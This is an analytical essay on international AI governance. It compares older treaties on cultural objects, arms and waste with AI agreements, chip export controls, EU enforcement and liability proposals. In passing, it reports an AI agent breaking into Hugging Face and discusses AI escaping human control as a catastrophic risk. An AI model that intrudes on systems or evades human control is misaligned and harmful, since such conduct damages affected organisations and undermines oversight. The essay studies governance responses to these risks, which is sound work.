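Two treaties on stolen and illegally exported cultural objects divide the work of enforcement differently. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted the first in 1970. It requires the state of origin to issue export certificates, and other parties to ban the import of inventoried objects stolen from museums or monuments. The state of origin can then ask for an object's return through diplomatic channels, but it must supply the evidence, pay the costs of return and compensate an innocent buyer. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that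 drafts common rules of private law, completed the second in 1995. It lets owners sue for stolen objects in the courts of the country where the objects turn up, and treats illegally excavated objects as stolen. The buyer must return the object and is compensated only if he proves that he took care when buying it. States can also ask a court to order the return of important objects that were exported illegally.

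| | UNESCO 1970 | UNIDROIT 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications needed | 3 | 5 |
| In force | 1972 | 1998 |
| Parties | More than 140 | More than 50 |
| United States | 1983 | No |
| France | 1997 | Signed only |
| Britain | 2002 | No |
| Switzerland | 2003 | Signed only |
| Germany | 2007 | No |
| Italy | 1978 | Yes |
| China | 1989 | Yes |

The thresholds were too low to affect who joined. The 1970 treaty attracted the market states because it imposed few duties on them, though they still took between 13 and 37 years to join. The United States also narrowed its duties when it joined. It restricts imports of looted archaeological material mainly through renewable agreements of up to five years with individual countries.

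The 1995 UNIDROIT Convention on stolen or illegally exported cultural objects would have required countries such as France and Switzerland to change property laws that protect good-faith buyers, and dealers there lobbied against it. Italy and China are both large art markets, but looting at home gave them a reason to join. China accepted the treaty in 1997, when its own art market was still small. The EU has since introduced import licences for some ancient objects, which put similar checks on European buyers, but under rules that European governments wrote themselves.

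### Arms: the exporter judges its own sales

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 puts the main duty on the exporting state, which must refuse a sale that would break a UN arms embargo, or one where it knows the weapons would be used for genocide or war crimes. For other sales, it must assess whether the weapons could be used for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, for terrorism or for organised crime, and refuse if an "overriding" risk remains after safeguards. Importing states mainly have to supply information when the exporter asks for it.

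France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain, which are among the largest arms exporters, all ratified the Arms Trade Treaty on the same day in April 2014. EU rules had required them to make similar assessments since 2008, so the treaty added little to their duties and might put competitors under the same ones. Each exporter also still decides for itself whether to license a sale. In 2019 a British court found that ministers had licensed arms for Saudi Arabia unlawfully, because they had not assessed whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken the laws of war in Yemen. The government made the assessment, decided that any violations were isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in 2020.

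India, a major arms buyer, abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, complaining that exporters could use it to cancel contracts without consequences. The treaty placed most of the work on exporters, but their duty to refuse certain sales also threatened importers' supply, which gave importing states a reason to stay out.

### Which sellers joined

The treaties can be compared by what they cost the states that profit from the trade, and by what those states lose if they stay out:

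| Treaty | Main new cost to the profiting side | Loss from staying out | Did its main states join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, consent | Notices, delay, some refusals | Trade with parties, unless a separate agreement allows it | Nearly all, but not the United States |
| Basel, export ban | Lost sales | None | Europe did; the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia did not |
| Cartagena | Notices, documents, some refusals | None | Brazil did; most of the Miami Group did not |
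| UNESCO 1970 | A narrow import ban | None | Yes, slowly |
| UNIDROIT 1995 | Court claims against buyers | None | Mostly not |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Risk assessments, some lost sales | None | Western Europe and China did; the United States and Russia did not |

Exporting and market states joined most readily when a treaty required controls they already had, or when staying out threatened their trade. European governments had their own waste ban and arms rules before they ratified the treaties. Both conditions applied to the treaty on consent to waste shipments, which has the most complete membership of the six. Western Europe twice accepted the strictest version of the duty on exporters, so the duty did not in itself keep exporting states from joining.

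The United States is the clearest counter-example. Its own law already required licences for arms exports and notice and consent for hazardous waste, yet it is not a party to either treaty. Gun owners' groups opposed the arms treaty, and the waste treaty stalled over legal powers. Low cost was not enough when nothing pushed the government to act. China is an exception in the other direction, since it joined the arms treaty in 2020 without any regional law that already bound it, a year after the United States had announced that it would not join.

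The ozone treaty's trade bans brought in reluctant states partly because those states needed the parties' markets. Most of these treaties have no such bans, and although Basel does, its Article 11 lets the largest non-party avoid them. Grain exporters also have little reason to join, because they must meet their customers' rules whether or not they ratify and can usually find another buyer if one refuses. For them, ratifying adds little except paperwork.

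## AI agreements signed and drafted so far

A state loses nothing by staying outside the first binding treaty on AI, just as with the rules on modified grain. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Two years later it had one of the five ratifications it needs to take effect. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, but no government has adopted them. In September 2026 the United States made two non-treaty arrangements, one with AI companies and the other with China.

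| | Council of Europe convention | Draft agreement on superintelligence | White House accord | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before harm | Risk management, documentation, oversight | Cap on training, tracking of AI chips, limits on research | Internal controls, outside auditor | Warnings of serious incidents, exchange of testing methods |
| Duties after harm | Ways to complain and seek a remedy | None among its main parts | None reported | None reported |
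| Who must join | Five signatories, at least three of them Council members | The United States and China first, then every state | Six companies signed | Two states |
| Treatment of outsiders | No penalty | Export controls, sanctions, disruption of their projects if needed | None | None |
| Status | One ratification | Proposal from November 2025 | Signed, voluntary | Talks under way |

### Duties under the Council of Europe convention

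The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (2024) covers AI systems, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Article 16, the convention's main preventive obligation, requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose. These measures must reflect the severity and likelihood of harm, and must include monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use. Each party must also consider whether to ban some uses. But each government designs its own measures, and the convention sets no limit on the size or abilities of a model. Numerical targets made states less likely to ratify environmental treaties, so their absence here should help ratification.

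Article 14 of the Council of Europe's AI convention sets out the duties that apply after harm. If a welfare office uses an AI system to reject applications, for example, a rejected applicant must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must have an authority to complain to. The convention requires such remedies only as far as a party's existing international obligations do, and only in ways that fit its own legal system. It is not a civil liability treaty, because it doesn't make the developer pay, require insurance or set up a fund. An applicant harmed by a foreign company's system would still have to rely on ordinary law to recover money.

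Negotiators spent about two years on the text and made trade-offs to reach consensus, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a report by the Berlin think tank GPPi. One trade-off was over how the convention applies to private firms. Public authorities and firms acting for them must follow the whole convention. For all other firms, each party can either apply the convention's principles and duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the same risks. Each party declares its choice and can change its declaration later.

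The choice was a concession to the United States, which might otherwise have left the talks, according to *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, an article on the political science blog The Loop. The EU accepted it although its own AI Act covers public and private bodies without an opt-out. The United States signed the treaty on the first day but has not ratified it.

Three signatories have declared how they will deal with private firms under the convention. The EU will apply it through the AI Act to firms that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Norway will apply the convention's duties to private firms directly. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead.

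The convention also leaves out much of what governments fear most from AI. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a very powerful model and keep it in the laboratory without the convention applying. OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*, a South Korean news report, lists the lack of any monitoring of research and development among the convention's limits.

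China cannot yet join the Council of Europe's AI convention because only Council members, the EU and states that helped to draft it can sign. Once the convention is in force, other states can join by invitation if all the parties agree.

### One ratification in two years

The convention must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after that condition is met. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of the Council's ministers in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified within days, the convention could not have entered into force before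 February 2027.

Some websites report that the Council of Europe's AI treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gave 1 November 2025 as the starting date and named Britain, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. But Britain and Norway have only signed it, and France has not signed.

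The way the threshold counts the EU partly explains the delay. The EU's ratification counts toward the five required but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately. If they leave the convention to the EU, the three must come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not.

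The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same threshold and reached it after 28 months. It had four ratifications at the age the AI convention reached in October 2026, when the AI convention had one. The five states that brought the cybercrime convention into force were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. All except Albania now belong to the EU and are therefore likely to leave ratification of the AI convention to it. Two years is not unusually long, since the Council's first data protection convention, from 1981, took more than four years to collect five ratifications.

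Ratification also requires work on domestic law. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify and asked its officials for a draft law by the end of 2026, so Switzerland was unlikely to ratify before then. The EU had already done this work by adopting the AI Act before it signed, much as it had with the waste ban and the arms rules.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law" in Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site. The convention is hard law in form because it is a treaty, not a code of ethics, but for now it works mainly as a signal because the bodies that would apply it have not started work. A government that signs can say it supports the world's first binding AI treaty, and the text is loose enough that the government does not have to change its laws straight away. Signing still has some legal effect, because a signatory has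 a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratification.

Portfolio adds a reason why governments might want to stop at that point. Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will start meeting. It would interpret the text and follow how parties carry it out. Although it will not be a court and cannot impose penalties, its expectations could over time limit what governments can do at home. Many governments treat AI as industrial policy and national security, and would be wary of such limits if their competitors had not accepted the same duties.

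This explanation fits the United States, where President Trump, who took office after the signature, opposes international regulation of AI. It fits Norway less well, because Norway declared on the day it signed that it would apply the convention to private firms, and a government that wanted only the credit for signing had no need to choose this stricter option. Norway's delay in ratifying could equally be due to the slow pace of parliament. Over the next few years, a delay caused by slow parliaments should end once a state has passed its own AI law, while a government that wanted only the credit for signing would still not ratify.

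The threshold could be met without any of the main AI powers. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are expected to adopt the AI Act through their single-market agreement with the EU, which would make ratification easy for them. Together with the EU and Switzerland, they would meet the threshold.

### China's organisation and a climate pledge

A second treaty has attracted more signatures in less time. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in that city. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists WAICO's aims as promoting international cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. The founders include Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according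 to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No major Western democracy signed, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026).

The blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), citing the Chinese Foreign Ministry, reports that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. The Russian site Klerk.ru lists 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's decree, so the date may apply only to Russia.

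The published accounts of WAICO describe training for developing countries, shared technology, joint research and coordinated national strategies, but mention no caps, inspections or duty to compensate. Members seem to gain training and a say in the new body's rules while giving up little, which would explain its quick start.

An agreement with easy terms can still attract few signatures. The Antalya AI Pledge, launched at the UN climate talks in Turkey on 16 November 2026, is a voluntary commitment to use cleaner energy and more efficient data centres, and to publish more about AI's environmental costs. Governments gained almost nothing by signing it. Only 11 had signed when the talks ended, according to Discover's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026), and neither the United States nor China was among them.

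### Washington's arrangements with companies and with China

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. No other government is a party, so China or Britain would have no right under it to object if a company dismissed its auditor.

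The US agreement with China is between governments, but it is mainly an agreement to talk. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

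US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a November speech, quoted in the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). He said that either country should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving AI, and that he expected the two to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The warning resembles the emergency call in the barge example, which counts as prevention. The exchange of testing methods concerns an earlier stage, but nothing Bessent described would require either country to test a model or hold one back.

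Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general Chinese account from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

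According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, by the US government's international broadcaster VOA, no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the agreement on military decisions. An unwritten understanding has no ratification, threshold or withdrawal clause, and the two governments can later disagree about what it covered. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supported the aim but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation if there are no clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans.

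The two governments remain rivals on AI. Before the trip, Bessent said they should have no illusions about their differences, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. Afterward, he said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### A draft ban on large training runs

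The strictest published draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), starts with a shared ban by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. The agreement would stop work towards superintelligence, which here means AI much better than people at every mental task. The ban could last decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. People could keep using today's AI systems.

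The limits apply to the computing power that developers use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation:

| Computing power used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover models that existed in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. The draft sets the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous model. Models trained under the limit would still improve as methods improve, so the agreement would also restrict some research.

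Enforcement would depend on controlling chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip managed 10^15 operations a second in practice, a hidden group of 16 would need about a week to reach the monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP.

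The member states would locate existing chips through sales records, intelligence, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-proof mechanisms on the chips might replace some inspections.

Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would form an Executive Council to govern it, and the council could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues aim for worldwide membership because they think a halt by only some states would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. The critical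 mass is therefore every state that could train a frontier model, and the two leading states matter mainly because they could bring in the rest.

The draft treats non-members more harshly than any treaty discussed so far. Members would stop exporting AI chips, and the materials and equipment for making them, to states outside the agreement. They would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to states that joined, and could impose economic sanctions and visa bans on states that refused. They would also disrupt any project towards superintelligence that went ahead anyway. The agreement's main parts do not include compensation, which is consistent with its aim of preventing extinction, a harm that compensation could not repair.

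Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the agreement they propose, and they include a staged version that builds up from current policies. They also list the ban's drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, and the risk of sensitive information leaking through inspections.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder agreement, the conditional AI safety treaty. It also sets a threshold of computing power, but developers could train above it if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. The stricter draft would instead stop large training runs until states agreed that they were safe. The United States and China would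 give up less by joining the milder treaty, but it would depend much more on the auditors noticing a danger in time.

### How a limit would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when governments that give up a potentially valuable technology can return to it, under an agreement that limits training as the strict draft does. The paper assumes that NATO's members and China have joined, but that some weaker states have not. It also assumes that the parties have no technical means of halting each other's AI development, so the main drawback of breaking the agreement is a damaged reputation.

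None of the eight older agreements in Finke's survey specifies what would have to be true for its restrictions to end because the danger had passed. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave. The table compares five of them with the two AI texts:

| Agreement | Duration | Notice before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months |
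| START (US–Soviet nuclear arms), 1991 | 15 years, then extensions of 5 | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first three years |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months, and not during an armed conflict |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Unlimited | Just over 3 months |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, with an extension of 2 | 4 months |

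Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit mainly by how accurately they track the danger, then by how much freedom they leave to governments, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether older treaties have used them. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race ahead when the limit expires. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but a government that disagreed with the panel might break the agreement. Waiting for a period without AI accidents would be simple, since databases already record incidents (370 in one database in 2025). But anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose, and a quiet period under the limit is poor evidence about what would happen without it.

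The recommended solution is to apply the limit immediately for five years while a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or end the agreement. The model is the 1985 ozone convention, but that convention postponed the restrictions themselves, and Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that.

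A party could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outsider that obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free of the limit by the time the outsider was ready. The remaining members would have the same four months to respond to the one that is leaving. The notice period is shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau.

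Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. Such a clause can cause disputes, since many states still do not accept that North Korea validly left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The parties could also deadlock at the end of the five years, because they have to agree on the new conditions. To avoid this, Finke suggests naming in advance a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough.

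## What the treaty record implies for frontier AI

The treaties that used trade restrictions to win members relied on customs officers, who could stop a refrigerator or a drum of waste at the dock. Customs officers see only part of the AI trade, because most of what a frontier developer sells travels as data.

### Where anyone can check

| What crosses the border | Main sources | Main destinations | Best place to check |
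|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | United States | Chip factories, mostly in Taiwan | The factory, since a design travels as a file |
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China | The border |
| Finished AI chips and servers | Taiwan, with memory from South Korea | Data centres in many countries | The border, if traders declare them honestly |
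| Rented computing power | Data centres in many countries | Companies anywhere | The data centre's customer records |
| Access to a model over the internet | United States, China | Nearly every country | The company that runs the model |
| Downloadable models | China, United States, France | Anyone with a copy | Nowhere, after release |

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and each one fills about forty freight containers. A few governments can therefore control this trade together. In 2023 the United States widened its controls on chip-making machines, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch ones, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reports that in December 2024 Washington extended its rules to some machines that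 foreign companies make with American technology.

AI chips are easy to hide. A server with eight of the best ones fits in a van, and smugglers have taken such chips into China. Rented computing power can't be inspected at a border, because the customer sends data to a chip that stays where it is, but the data centre's operator knows who pays the bill. A downloadable model such as DeepSeek-R1 fits on a portable hard drive, and once its developer has published it, no government can find out who has a copy.

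Several states both import and export in this trade. The United States designs the chips, buys most of them finished from Taiwan and sells access to models. Malaysia imports chips and sells computing power. China wants more foreign chips than it can get and releases many of its models for free. A treaty that placed its burdens on "exporting states" would fall on different governments depending on whether it covered chips, computing power or models.

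### American controls on chips and rented computing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of these chips, and data centres there sold time on them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This appeared to be legal because American officials had advised that a company providing only computing capacity was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

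A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the data centre will not show how it checks its customers, the law presumes that the seller knew, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chips already abroad can also need a new authorisation if the data centre starts serving such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

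The limit still leaves room for a large training run. If each chip manages 10^15 operations a second in practice, 750 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. That is the level above which the strictest draft agreement would ban training. (An older control covers Chinese customers that use more than half of a data centre's capacity.)

The US government pays for the licensing, chip companies lose sales, and data-centre operators abroad pay for the customer checks. The operators' governments had no say in the rule, which also requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips sent to Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the four Southeast Asian countries. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

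The rule resembles the ozone treaty's trade bans, but it gives outsiders a different choice. South Korea could end the threat to its electronics exports by joining the Montreal Protocol, whereas China can't end the chip controls by accepting limits on training, because the controls are meant to keep advanced computing power from it. A trade restriction draws outsiders into a treaty only if joining lifts the restriction. An agreement could offer chips to states that joined, as the strict draft does with access to AI infrastructure, but the United States would then give up part of the lead that its controls protect.

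Beijing would also have to believe that the offer would last, and American chip policy has changed often. Washington published a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, never enforced it and has now repealed it. In January 2026 it stopped presuming it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began judging them case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The conditions for sellers included testing in the United States and checks on remote users (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The new limits on renting followed ten months later.

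The November rule also removed an export control on the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That control was part of the rule that Washington never enforced.

### European conditions on models

The European Union enforces its AI rules as an importer of the technology. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, run its own tests and order corrections. Companies behind the most advanced models must address risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

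In extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a spokesman said in September (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power does not depend on border checks, because the order goes to a company that wants to keep its European customers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

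American grain farmers meet European rules on modified crops even though their government never joined the treaty on such crops. American AI companies can likewise follow EU rules without their government joining a treaty. EU rules may therefore make models safer in Europe without giving the United States a reason to join one.

The threat of a recall also has to be believable. In the earlier two-state example, an importer could press the exporter only if it would rather go without the product. European companies that have built their work on an American model would not want to lose it. The Commission could more easily restrict one model that has several rivals than all American models. The EU also risks retaliation. After it announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a separate law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels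 Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

These powers would not prevent some harms. A recall order cannot delete copies of a downloadable model, and the threat of losing the European market would do little to deter a developer that does not sell there. An AI agent can also cause damage before anybody offers it for sale. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, and a similar agent could attack a European server just as easily.

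The EU also depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to develop the ability to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The waste treaty had the same weakness when importing states had no office able to judge the notices they received.

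### Harm that money cannot repair

The International Law Commission's reason for putting prevention first applies more strongly to the worst harms people fear from AI. After human extinction, no one would be left to compensate. A developer cannot take back a dangerous model after publishing it, and a state that loses a decisive military lead to a rival may never be able to claim damages from that rival.

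Even where money could repair the harm, a company might not have enough. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million a year. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely. Shavell gives this as one reason to regulate in advance.

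Prevention works only if somebody knows what to prevent. A regulator can count chips or require tests for a known danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but it is much harder to write a rule against a failure nobody has thought of.

### Victims that prevention misses

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that scholars and regulators have focused on preventing harm from AI and neglected what happens after harm occurs. AI systems change after release as companies retrain them and people find new uses for them, so no list of risks will be complete. People who are harmed have to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its makers don't fully understand and that several companies may have helped build.

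In one of Tran's examples, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American developer. A patient who receives wrong advice may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. In a real case, an Australian mayor considered suing after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead.

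Money can repair harms of this size, and insurers have begun to sell cover for chatbots' mistakes. The arguments for prevention and for remedies mostly concern different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. The hard cases fall between these two kinds of harm, such as a cyberattack that costs thousands of foreign companies more than the developer can pay.

Tran looks for a model in the nuclear liability treaties, but applying them to AI raises several difficulties:

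| Feature of the nuclear treaties | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|
| One operator is liable | A developer, a company that adapts the model and a company that offers it to the public may all be involved |
| An accident is easy to recognise | Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident |
| High minimum cover (€1.5 billion under the Paris Convention, across three layers) | Poorer states and small companies could not provide it |
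| Claims expire after a fixed time | Bias or the spread of false beliefs may have no clear start and no single victim |
| Public money covers the largest losses | Taxpayers would carry the risk while private companies kept the profits |

Tran thinks choosing one liable actor for AI may be close to infeasible, but that seems too pessimistic for frontier models. Channelling has never depended on finding out who caused an accident. A treaty could make the company that trained the underlying model liable, at least for damage above a set amount, because only a few rich companies can train such models. The rule would fit downloadable models badly, since their developers do not know who adapts them and cannot charge them for the insurance.

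The EU has tried to fill part of the gap. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harm. Lawmakers never adopted it, and in 2025 the Commission decided to withdraw it. The AI Act, which mainly aims to prevent harm, became law in 2024.

The EU also revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, so the failure of one liability directive does not necessarily show that governments accept prevention more readily than liability. The revised version makes manufacturers pay for injury and property damage from defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's representative in the EU. The directive that failed would have helped with other kinds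 of harm, such as discrimination. The EU's experience shows that liability for AI is possible among states that already share a legislature and a body of product law, which most parties to a worldwide treaty would not.

An AI fund could instead follow the oil fund, which charges importers, and charge companies in member states that buy access to models. If they spent $50 billion a year, a levy of 0.5% would raise $250 million a year, and neither the United States nor China would have to join. But the developers would pay nothing, so the fund would compensate victims without making anyone more careful.

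### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an agreement that gives states a commercial reason to join. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing AI, check whether each state enforced them, and certify those that did. Each state would remain responsible for its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to send those states chips and other inputs, and certification could require states to enforce both restrictions.

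The proposal borrows from the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative issued it as a technical report in August 2023, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still cites that version.

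In theory this is the tipping game with a trade penalty, since each new member closes another market to outsiders, which gives them more reason to join. The auditors would examine a state's regulators, which should alarm companies less than having foreign inspectors in their laboratories.

The import ban would be hard to enforce. The ozone treaty's parties dropped their plan to ban goods made with CFCs because traces of the gases were too costly to detect. A car whose designers used an uncertified model carries no trace of it. Members could more easily block direct access to models from uncertified states, and withholding chips would be easier still.

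But withholding chips works only if the states that control their supply are members. If the United States stayed out, the others would have to stop using American models, and they could not credibly threaten to withhold chips from a country whose companies design most of them. The scheme could help bring in smaller states once the United States had joined, but it would help much less in getting the United States to join.

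The organisation would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty addressed the same four functions in similar terms, but agreed on little else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, most use a written description, and only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. The same model could be covered by the rules in South Korea but not elsewhere. The organisation would probably have to certify what each state's rules achieve and leave the wording to national law.

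A certificate would cover only civilian AI, as the report's title indicates, so a government could pass the audit while keeping its most dangerous work in a military programme.

### A threshold measured in computing power

Drafters could copy the ozone and climate treaties and require ratification by states that hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, published a dataset of AI supercomputers in early 2025 that put about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered only about a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and the shares have probably moved since, so the figures are rough. They give these results:

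| Share required | Smallest groups that meet it | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | United States, or China with everybody else | Nobody |
| 55%, as in Kyoto | United States | United States |
| 80% | United States with China, or with half of the other states' share | United States |
| 90% | United States and China | United States, China |
| 95% | United States, China and half of the other states' share | United States, China |

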